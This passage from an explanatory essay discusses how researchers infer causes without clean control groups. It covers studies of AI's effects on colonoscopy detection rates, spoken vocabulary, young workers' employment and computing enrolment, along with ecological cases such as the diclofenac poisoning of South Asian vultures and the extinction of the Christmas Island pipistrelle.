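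BACI also did 1.3 to 1.8 times as well as randomised trials. Pescott and Stewart, in *Simulation-based study design accuracy weights are not generalisable*, call this an odd conclusion, because researchers normally regard randomised trials as the best evidence of cause. They trace it to the simulations' reliance on a single way of calculating the effect. The result may arise because a trial that measures people only afterwards retains any chance difference between the groups at the start, which BACI subtracts. That would be a reason to add earlier measurements to a trial, but not to give up randomisation.

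Pescott and Stewart also object to the "accuracy weights" that Christie and colleagues derived for combining studies of different designs. A general score for a design can't capture what went wrong in a particular study, so they advise examining each study critically instead.

In 2020 the group tested the designs on real data. They collected 49 environmental datasets with measurements of exposed and control sites before and after an impact, and discarded parts of each to imitate the weaker designs. Across 1,036 outcomes, such as the abundance of one species, before-after estimates had by far the largest bias, even when the data came from randomised experiments. Control-impact estimates were only slightly more biased than BACI ones, and randomised comparisons had almost no bias.

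The real data reversed the order found in the simulations, which had ranked control-impact slightly below before-after. This supports Pescott and Stewart's doubts about general weights. The order probably reversed because a cold winter changes animal numbers everywhere, and a before-after comparison attributes the whole change to the dam. The 49 datasets may exaggerate the faults of simple designs, because ecologists may choose BACI where they expect a simple comparison to mislead.

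Most studies do not use the stronger designs. Randomised and BACI studies made up 23% of 4,260 studies of conservation measures, and an average of 36% of the studies in 32 reviews of social programmes.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from a before-after study. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen and was active only on randomly chosen days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

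The 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction of AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in the three months afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The later patients were more often men, which should have raised the rate, and slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

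An adjustment of that kind cannot account for other changes that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do most of the looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, so part of the change may be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn.

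Including four similar centres without AI would have made this a BACI study, because the suspension would have affected them too. If their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 24%, the estimated effect of AI would be a drop of about 2 percentage points instead of 6. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and probably didn't forget how to recognize an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would have been no better for the patients.

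### A control group made of words

No large English-speaking country stayed free of ChatGPT's influence long enough to serve as a control for changes in spoken English. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore compared words with other words. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026 that a classifier judged to be mostly unscripted. In unscripted speech, people have to think of a word like "delve" themselves rather than paste it in, as they can when writing an article.

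The method, called synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison from several unexposed cases. For "delve", Yakura and colleagues took 100 words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had changed similarly in the six years before ChatGPT's release. They then calculated the weighted average of these words' use that best matched the use of "delve" over that period. After the release, this average estimates how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

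In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes with "delve" was 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (margin of error 22% to 63%). To see how often the method finds such gaps by chance, Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT favoured it. None departed from its synthetic control as strongly as "delve" did. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 rose, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers pretended that the release had come earlier, they found no such rise.

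The increase in speech is tiny compared with the one Kobak and colleagues found in biomedical abstracts, which fits their assumption that borrowing is much smaller than direct use. The increase had also reversed by early 2026, when "delve" was 15% below its synthetic control in the same podcasts, probably because people had come to associate it with AI. Anyone who compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the increase and concluded that ChatGPT made the word rarer.

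Yakura and colleagues' "binding assumption" is that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words. They left out close synonyms of each word they studied, because people might use "explore" less as they use "delve" more. But a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could change the whole vocabulary a little, and this comparison would miss any change that all the words shared.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to say, for example, "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment leaves little doubt that people pick up words from chatbots, though it lasted only minutes and used words the participants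 already knew.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Research on hiring often ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) combines such a ranking with monthly records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 version follows the same firms until June 2026.

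Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81 of what it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, a shortfall of about 19%. This calculation has the same form as a before-after-control-impact (BACI) comparison, with the less exposed occupations as the control group.

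A second comparison is with older workers in the same occupations. They show no similar gap, so a general slump in those occupations probably doesn't explain the gap among young workers. That gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more young workers leaving, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say they have not estimated a causal effect.

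The main difficulty is the assumption of parallel trends. During the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below their 2018–2019 position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction of the pandemic gain alone would have stopped at the old level. That is a good argument, though firms that had overhired might have kept avoiding beginners for some time.

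Education is harder to rule out. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrinks the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. Either something else has damaged the market for young graduates, or AI affects graduates most because it is good at what universities teach. The payroll data can't separate these explanations well, since none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates.

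The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error included zero. The two sources' results are much closer for professional, information and financial services.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against blaming AI, and calls ChatGPT's launch "a faulty natural experiment". In US unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before the launch, and then levelled off. Graduates from the class of 2021 onwards also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap too opened before the launch.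 When Frank and colleagues allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the apparent effect of the launch vanished.

*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, also questions the link with AI. They had suggested interest rates as an explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this, and the 18-point difference hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not suit office work. The test by Frank and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that interest rates stayed high while AI was spreading, making it hard for any statistical model to separate the two effects. Their unemployment data end in October 2025, whereas the payroll gap was still widening in 2026, after rates had come down.

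Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment in summer 2026. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to program but works in a shop counts as employed. Young people's total employment in the payroll data fell by only about 2%. Many firms seem to be hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but AI could account for anywhere from a small part of this decline to nearly all of it.

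### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

In a natural experiment, an event rather than a researcher separates people into exposed and unexposed groups. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Programmers in other European countries kept their access and could serve as the control group for programmers in Italy.

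*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian programmers with others during Italy's ChatGPT ban, using data on more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The result therefore depended on which programmers were studied and what was measured.

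The ban also wasn't complete. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians turned to tools for bypassing internet blocks, and GitHub's own AI assistant remained available. Most importantly, four weeks without ChatGPT could reveal that programmers had come to rely on it, but are too few to show whether years of use weaken a skill.

### Randomised studies of skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the learning task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

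Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. The study was a randomised experiment, but this part of it is a control-impact comparison, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The more curious ones may have learned more in any case, so the difference does not show that asking for explanations prevents the harm.

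Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial in which nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics over several sessions. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

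Both trials are good evidence that AI can reduce how much people learn in a session. Neither shows that experienced people lose what they already know, or that the gap persists after a year. A randomised study of those questions would have to withhold AI from some people for much longer.

### When the control group disappears

A control group is useful only if the exposure doesn't affect it. When it does, researchers call the effect spillover. Suppose an exposed site and a control site each have 100 birds, and a new wind farm drives 10 birds from the exposed site to the control site. A survey now finds 90 birds at the exposed site and 110 at the control site, so BACI gives an effect of −20, although 10 birds moved and none died.

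A similar effect could exaggerate the gap in the payroll data. If AI keeps young people out of exposed jobs and they take less exposed ones instead, they shrink the exposed group and enlarge the group it is compared with. The 19% shortfall is therefore not an estimate of how many young people AI has put out of work.

Spillover can also hide harm. If teachers stop setting essays because chatbots can write them, pupils who never use a chatbot will get less practice too. Both groups may then write worse, and the difference between them will show only the additional effect of a pupil's own use.

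Randomised trials have the same weakness. Before the AI system arrived in the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with the system and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures would suggest that AI improves detection by about 3 percentage points, and would miss the fall in unassisted detection. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in earlier trials of such systems came from doctors in the control condition doing worse than usual.

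As AI spreads, the difference in exposure between any two groups shrinks. Suppose using AI lowers a person's score by 4 points. A group in which everyone uses it will score 4 points below a similar group in which nobody does. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other use it, the difference is only 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 points. Detecting this smaller difference with the same confidence takes about 44 times as many people. The 20% who don't use AI are also likely to be unusual, for example because they dislike computers or do work that AI can't help with.

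### Comparisons that are still possible

Where everybody uses AI to some extent, researchers can compare different amounts of use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with US states as well as occupations. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and fell least in the states with the least use. Another cause could plausibly explain this result only if it followed the same pattern across states. Overhiring by technology firms is one candidate, because states that use a lot of AI may also have had more firms that overhired.

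A gradient among users is also weak evidence of how people would score without AI. If people who use it for two hours a week score 68 and those who use it for six hours score 64, a straight line puts non-users at 70. But if most of the harm comes from the first hour, non-users would score above 70, and data on users alone could not show this.

Introducing AI in stages allows a stronger comparison. An education ministry that can't train all its teachers at once could draw lots to decide which schools get an AI tutor this year, next year or the year after. The schools still waiting are the control group, and the lottery is also a fair way to decide who goes first.

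Groups that already use an AI can be misleading controls, particularly when its effects build up slowly. Suppose an AI tutor lowers unaided scores by 1 point for each year of use. School A introduces it at the start of 2027 and school B at the start of 2028. During 2028, both schools' averages drop by 1 point, so an analyst who uses school A as the control will wrongly conclude that the tutor had no effect on school B. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing new adopters only with schools that have not yet started, but this becomes impossible once the last school joins.

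A holdout group avoids that deadline. Software companies often withhold a new feature from a small random share of users for months to learn what it does. An AI company could do this with a feature that lets a chatbot remember personal conversations, and ask both groups about loneliness every year. Some people in the holdout group would switch to a rival chatbot. Researchers should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because those who switch may be the loneliest. The result would show the effect of offering the feature, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it.

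To study effects on skills, it is better to withhold AI from whole workplaces than on certain days or from certain individuals. The Polish trial switched the AI on and off by date, so no doctor remained unexposed. Randomly assigning whole centres to start using AI either now or in three years would have kept some doctors as a control group and made them less likely to pick up habits from colleagues who used it. But if the AI does help find more adenomas, patients at the waiting centres would go without that benefit, and an ethics committee would have to weigh this harm against what researchers could learn about doctors' skills from the delay.

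Even after everyone has adopted a tool, researchers can pay a random group to stop using it. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. But stopping may not undo the effects of earlier use. A programmer who has delegated debugging to AI for four years may not recover the skill in four weeks, so programmers who stopped and those who continued could score equally badly on a debugging test.

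## Finding the cause when no clean comparison exists

Researchers have to plan lotteries and holdout groups in advance, and often they haven't. By the time a harm is obvious, its cause may have spread so widely that they can't find an unexposed group. Biologists faced this problem around 2000, when vultures were disappearing throughout the Indian subcontinent.

### Why the vultures died

In the 1980s the Oriental white-backed vulture was probably the most common large bird of prey in the world. It fed mostly on dead livestock, which was plentiful because many Indians do not slaughter cows and leave dead ones in the open. *The race to prevent the extinction of South Asian vultures* (Pain, Bowden and colleagues, 2008) reports that a repeat survey along Indian roads in 2000 found 96% fewer vultures than the first survey had in 1991–93. The real decline was larger, because vultures had been so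 numerous during the first survey that the surveyors recorded only groups of five or more.

Ecologists often diagnose a decline by comparing the declining population with a stable one of the same species. Every vulture population seemed to be collapsing except a small remnant in Cambodia, so the biologists started from the speed of the collapse instead. In a healthy population, perhaps 5% of adult vultures die each year. Even if the birds had stopped raising young altogether, their numbers would have fallen by only about 5% a year. They were falling by about half each year, so something was killing the adults. That ruled out breeding failure as the main cause, including failure from thin eggshells like those DDT had caused in peregrines.

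In *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004), Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues examined 259 dead vultures. In 219, uric acid crystals coated the internal organs, a condition called visceral gout that usually follows kidney failure. Of the 28 birds with gout that they could examine in detail, 26 had good muscle and fat, so hunger was not the explanation.

By late 2002, an infectious disease seemed the most likely cause of the vultures' decline. In 1999, suspicion of a virus had already led to the withdrawal of a paper that blamed pesticides, shortly before a journal was due to publish it (Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug*). The decline also seemed to spread like an epidemic. It began in India and reached Pakistan several years later, where sick-looking birds were most common near the Indian border. Researchers isolated two new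 microbes from vultures but found no evidence linking either to the deaths. This didn't rule out disease, because pathogens are hard to find. Pain and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar pollutant is also hard to find.

Oaks and colleagues tested dead birds for the known causes of kidney failure. They found no avian influenza, infectious bronchitis or West Nile virus, and no toxic levels of lead, mercury or cadmium. Pesticides were absent or at levels too low to kill the birds. The kidneys had failed suddenly and without the inflammation typical of an infection, which suggested a poison that nobody had tested for.

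Since the vultures ate livestock, the team asked 74 vets and sellers of veterinary medicines which drugs could damage the kidneys and enter the body through food. Only diclofenac, a painkiller, fitted both criteria. The team found it in the kidneys of all 25 vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 that had died of other causes, such as a collision with a car. Comparing these two groups of dead birds made up for the lack of a healthy population.

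The match was perfect, but kidney failure could have caused the residues, because diseased kidneys might clear drugs slowly. To test whether the drug was the cause, the team fed 20 captive vultures meat from treated livestock. Two of the eight birds on the lowest doses died, as did one of the two on middle doses and all ten on the highest. The dead birds' kidneys had the same damage as those of the wild birds. Six vultures that ate untreated meat stayed healthy.

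The timing of the drug's introduction also explained the apparent epidemic. Most of the Indian vets researchers interviewed had been using diclofenac since 1993–94 or earlier, but vets in Pakistan could get it only from 1998. *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) reported the same link between residues and gout in birds from India and Nepal, so the poisoning was not limited to one province of Pakistan.

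Many scientists still doubted that diclofenac could have done so much damage. Cattle clear the drug within about a week, so only an animal that died soon after treatment would be dangerous to vultures. Green and colleagues (2004), in *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines*, modelled a vulture population and found that between 0.13% and 0.75% of carcasses would have to be lethal to cause the decline, depending on the species, the place and the assumptions.

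A simplified calculation shows how so few lethal carcasses could kill so many vultures. Suppose a vulture eats a large meal every three days, or about 120 a year, and a share *c* of carcasses is lethal. Its chance of surviving a year of meals is (1 − *c*)¹²⁰. Half the birds would die within a year if *c* were only 0.58%.

This showed how much contamination would be needed to explain the decline, but not how much there was. Researchers therefore collected 1,848 liver samples from dead livestock at 67 sites in India, and 10.1% contained detectable diclofenac. Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007), in *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, used these samples to predict a decline of 80% to 99% a year. The observed decline was 48% a year. The difference was within the margin of error, and the drug was abundant enough to explain the collapse without any other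 cause.

### A procedure for comparing causes

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a formal procedure for such investigations in rivers, lakes and estuaries, called CADDIS (Causal Analysis/Diagnosis Decision Information System). The vulture investigation followed much the same logic but did not inspire the procedure, since EPA's *Technical Assistance and Guidance Documents* date the underlying guidance to 2000.

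There was a practical need to find the causes of environmental damage. According to ECOS (2016), an association of state environmental agencies, more than 36,000 American waters failed to meet quality standards, and for most of them nobody had formally assessed the cause. A town that misidentifies the cause may spend its budget cleaning up sewage and still have no fish in its river.

EPA's *CADDIS Volume 1* has five steps. Investigators define the case, list candidate causes, evaluate data from the case, evaluate data from elsewhere, and identify the probable cause. Suppose trout have vanished from a stretch of river, and the candidates are sewage, silt from a building site and copper from an old mine. EPA's *Summary Tables of Types of Evidence* describe more than a dozen kinds of evidence, of which five do most of the work:

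- **Co-occurrence:** Trout should be missing where the cause is present and survive where it is absent. If they thrive in a side stream full of silt, silt becomes less likely.
- **Time order:** The cause has to come before the effect. If the trout vanished before the building work began, the building site can't be responsible.
- **Dose-response:** There should be fewer trout where there is more copper.
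- **Mechanism:** There should be a known way for the cause to produce the effect, and signs that it did, such as copper in the gills of dead fish.
- **Experiment:** Trout kept in cages below the mine should die more often than trout caged above it, or the population should recover when somebody stops the leak.

Investigators score how strongly each piece of evidence supports or weakens each candidate cause, then compare the candidates. A single decisive finding, such as the effect starting before the proposed cause, can rule out a candidate that all the other evidence supports. The EPA advises keeping a candidate on a second list if the evidence against it is unconvincing, in case the main candidates fail.

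The procedure can only choose among the causes that somebody has listed. In 2002, infectious disease was the best remaining explanation for the vultures' deaths because diclofenac was not yet on the list. With AI, the usual danger is that investigators think of AI first and don't look hard for other causes. Experiments also provide weaker evidence about AI. Biologists could give captive vultures a fatal dose of diclofenac, but nobody may deliberately destroy a person's skills to test a chatbot's effects, so trials on people must be short and their effects reversible.

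### Fingerprints

A pattern of effects can sometimes identify its cause, because other causes would produce different patterns. Climate scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint. If a brighter sun were heating the Earth, both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it should warm. Extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, because it helps the thin air there radiate heat into space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted this cooling in 1967, more than a decade before satellites began to monitor the stratosphere's temperature. Measurements have since shown that the lower atmosphere is warming and the stratosphere is cooling, so the sun can't be the main cause. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, but scientists can separate its effect from that of carbon dioxide because the two differ in height and timing.

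When several causes act together, scientists estimate how much of each one's pattern the measurements contain:

observed change = a × greenhouse pattern + b × solar pattern + natural variation

Suppose, in invented units, that the greenhouse pattern is +1 near the ground and −2 in the stratosphere, and the solar pattern is +1 in both. If the measured changes are +1 and −1.4 and natural variation is negligible, the only solution is a = 0.8 for the greenhouse pattern and b = 0.2 for the solar one. With the ground measurement alone, any a and b that add up to 1 would fit. The stratospheric measurement helps because the two causes push the temperature there in opposite directions. If their patterns were the same everywhere, more data would not separate them.

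### What share is due to the cause?

For events that either happen or don't, such as a heatwave or a failed exam, researchers often calculate an attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = 1 − P0 / P1

P1 is the probability of the event with the cause, and P0 is its probability without it. In 2004, Stott, Stone and Allen estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003. That corresponds to an attributable fraction of at least 0.5.

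Suppose 14% of trainee programmers fail a debugging test taken without AI, and only 10% would have failed if AI assistants had never existed. The fraction of failures attributable to AI is then 1 − 0.10 / 0.14, or 29%, though nobody can tell which failures those are. This estimate depends heavily on the counterfactual failure rate. If 12% would have failed anyway, AI accounts for only 14% of the failures.

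Similarly, Green and colleagues estimated in 2004 that diclofenac caused between 71% and 100% of vulture deaths beyond the normal number, depending on the assumptions of their model.

Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. If trainees lose a skill only when they use AI and their employer has cut training, and neither alone is enough, removing either cause would prevent the whole loss, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. An AI company and an employer could then each truthfully blame the other.

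### Why fewer Americans are studying computing

In fall 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. These figures are preliminary because only about 46% of institutions had reported (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026). But enrolment in the field had also fallen the year before, so there is little reason to doubt the decline.

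Its cause is much less certain, and there is no group of colleges whose students have never heard of ChatGPT. AI could deter students by taking over work that beginners used to do, or merely by making students expect this. The main candidates are:

| Candidate cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| AI, through jobs or expectations | Majors that lead to jobs at high risk from AI lost students, and many students say AI made them reconsider | The number of new majors kept rising for two years after ChatGPT appeared |
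| A hiring slump of other origin | Technology firms laid off many workers, and interest rates rose in 2022 | Enrolment was still falling in 2026, after rates had come down |
| Correction after a boom | Enrolment had grown very fast, and it also fell after the dot-com crash | The earlier fall followed a crash, so a boom alone may not explain the timing |
| Policy on foreign students | Master's programmes, which depend on foreign students, shrank most in 2025 | Most undergraduates are not foreign, and two-year colleges lost students too |

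The evidence for AI as the cause includes a form of dose-response. Economists at Goldman Sachs ranked more than 180 majors by how far AI threatened the jobs their graduates usually took. In 2025–26, computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10% of their students, while healthcare and engineering gained about 3% on average. Enrolment had shown no such pattern before 2024–25 (Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*). In a survey that Goldman cites, 42% of students working towards a bachelor's degree had reconsidered their major because of AI. This supports the proposed mechanism, although students who reconsider their major may not leave it.

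The result of the dose-response test depends on how the majors are ranked. Goldman treats engineering as relatively safe, but economists affiliated with the US Census Bureau place it among the most exposed majors, along with computer science, accounting and journalism. By their ranking, at least one highly exposed field has been gaining students. In a working paper that Palmer (2026) describes in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, they also found that graduates in the most exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to find initial employment than before ChatGPT, and that their initial earnings had fallen by 13%. The divergence began in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising and technology firms were cutting staff, so the evidence does not establish the headline's claim that AI was the cause. The same overlap in timing complicates the payroll comparison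 of young workers.

The timing fits several of the candidate causes poorly. In the departments that the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* followed from year to year, the number of new computer science majors peaked in 2024 and then dropped by 12.9%. A two-year delay after ChatGPT is plausible if students wait to see how older friends fare in the job market. The timing is also consistent with the end of a boom. Four-year enrolment grew by 56% between 2018 and 2024, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). At Dartmouth College the number of majors peaked in 2021, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline there.

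New majors are a better guide to timing than total enrolment, which includes people who chose the subject years earlier. In 2025 total computer science enrolment in the same departments fell by only 4.1%. The large drop in the total in 2026 may therefore partly reflect decisions students made in 2024 and 2025.

Policy on foreign students is unlikely to explain all of the 12.4% fall in computer science undergraduates. Among those whose residency the Computing Research Association knows, about 15% are foreign. If that share is typical, the number of foreign undergraduates would have had to drop by more than four fifths in one year to cause the whole fall. Policy could matter much more at the master's level, where enrolment fell by roughly 26% in 2025. Foreign students make up over half of new admissions in some departments, and the association names visa problems as one probable factor.

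The table leaves out some less obvious possible causes. Jacob Light, a Stanford economist who found a similar decline in records of college courses, also lists weaker preparation in mathematics and the rise of data science as a separate subject (The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*). At Berkeley, the head of the department blames a limit on places, not a lack of demand, and combined enrolment in three related programmes grew by nearly a thousand between 2020 and 2025 (*At Berkeley, the enrollment dip*). Students moving to neighbouring subjects could explain part of the national fall. But the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reported declines in nearly every major group within computing, so students switching between computing subjects can't explain much of it.

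Researchers could separate the candidates better by looking for fingerprints, because each predicts a different pattern across colleges and subjects:

- If a boom is ending, the colleges that grew fastest should lose the most students, whatever their students think of AI.
- If visa policy is responsible, the losses should be among foreign students, and domestic enrolment should hold steady.
- If the cause is a general slump in technology hiring, students should also avoid subjects that lead to the same employers but are less exposed to AI. Enrolment should recover when hiring does, even if AI keeps improving.
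- If AI is responsible, losses should follow exposure to AI within the technology subjects. They should also appear in countries with different visa rules and interest rates.

Colleges already hold many of the necessary figures. They should count applications as well as students, because a limit on places reduces enrolment but not applications. Researchers could separate AI's effect on jobs from students' fear of it by giving a randomly chosen half of a group of school-leavers accurate figures on the employment of recent computing graduates. If the informed half chose computing more often, exaggerated fears were probably keeping some students away.

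On present evidence, AI and the end of the boom probably both contributed to the undergraduate decline, and policy on foreign students explains little of it. Nobody can yet say how much of the decline is due to AI. It is also unclear whether the decline is harmful. If jobs for beginners are disappearing, a student who chooses nursing instead may have made a good decision.

### Whose AI was it?

Even if researchers knew that AI had caused 40% of some decline, they would not know how much of that share each developer had caused. Chemists can sometimes solve this problem for pollutants. Crude oils from different fields, for example, contain different mixtures of compounds and carbon isotopes. After the Exxon Valdez spill, chemists found that some of the tar on nearby beaches came from Californian oil, although the tanker had carried Alaskan oil. The tar had probably escaped from storage tanks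 during an earthquake in 1964.

Diclofenac offers no such clue, because the molecule in a vulture's kidney is the same whichever company made it. Pain and colleagues report that more than 50 Indian companies made veterinary versions. Courts have faced this problem with DES, a drug that many companies sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, few daughters could prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share.

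Market share worked for DES because the pills were essentially identical. Chatbots differ in their effects, so usage shares, the obvious equivalent for AI, could misstate each developer's contribution. Suppose pupils spend 60% of their chatbot hours with developer A's product and 40% with developer B's, but an hour with B's reduces unaided skill three times as much. A's contribution is 60 × 1 = 60 and B's is 40 × 3 = 120, so B is responsible for two thirds of the loss with less than half the use. Nobody knows the usage shares well either, because people switch between products and can run open-weight models on their own computers.

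A model's writing style can help identify it, much as the chemistry of spilled oil can help identify the source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that was 97% accurate at identifying which of five chatbots had written a text. A monitor might use such differences in style to estimate how much of the AI-written text in a set of papers came from each developer. The estimate would be less reliable if people had edited the texts, or if developers had trained one model on another's output, which makes their styles more alike. If two chatbots favour the same word, a monitor can't tell from its spread in people's speech which chatbot they learned it from. The method doesn't work for lost skills, because a pupil's wrong answer in an exam doesn't show which chatbot did their homework the year before.

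When the effects of several products depend on each other, dividing the total effect among them is hard even with perfect records. Suppose product A alone lowers a person's score by 1 point, product B alone lowers it by 2, and both together lower it by 4. A standard rule from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each product adds to the loss when it comes first and when it comes second. A adds 1 point or 2, so its share is 1.5 points. B adds 2 or 3, so its share is 2.5. The shares add up to the full 4 points, but this division is a convention about fairness that no experiment could show to be wrong.

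Trials that compare products directly would provide some of the missing information. The Turkish mathematics trial compared two versions of a chatbot. Repeating it with each widely used chatbot would give an estimate of each one's harm per hour of use. Multiplying that by the hours people spend with each product would give a rough division of the harm among developers, at least for effects that appear within the length of a trial.

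## Deciding when to act on a signal

If a trial ranked chatbots by the harm they do per hour, somebody would still have to decide what to do about the result, and that decision can take longer than the research. This happened with the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how the bat died out while biologists were counting it.

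### Counting the last bats

The bat was still common in 1984. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 found a marked decline, and in 2001 the Australian government listed the species as endangered. Biologists monitored it intensively from 2004. By 2006 they could show that the population had fallen by more than 80% between 1994 and 2005, and the government changed the bat's status to critically endangered. The government's scientific committee warned that the species might need radical measures such as captive breeding. The biologists who ran the monitoring urged the minister to catch the remaining bats at once.

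Nobody had caught any of the bats by January 2009, when perhaps 20 were left and the biologists predicted extinction by June. The minister recommended a breeding trial on a similar species, although people had known how to keep such bats for 40 years. The minister then set up an expert group. On 28 June the group advised catching the bats as soon as practicable, and the government agreed on 1 July. In August the rescuers found a single bat but could not catch it. A detector recorded the last known call on 26 August.

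In 2006 the government could have started a breeding programme, continued research into the threats, or openly decided to spend the money on other species. It made no decision, and Martin and colleagues describe how the bat was monitored until it went extinct.

The paper contrasts this case with that of the orange-bellied parrot, which had had a recovery team of scientists, officials and volunteers since the 1980s. In March 2010 the team concluded that the parrot would disappear from the wild within three to five years. It decided to enlarge the captive population, and work began within a day. Of the two recovery plans, only the parrot's had specified what people should do in response to the monitoring.

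The comparison somewhat overstates the recovery team's achievement, because about 170 parrots already lived in captivity and the team only had to add to them. Martin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on these species, also concede that the bat may have been beyond saving, but the three-year delay removed any chance of finding out.

### Fixing the question first

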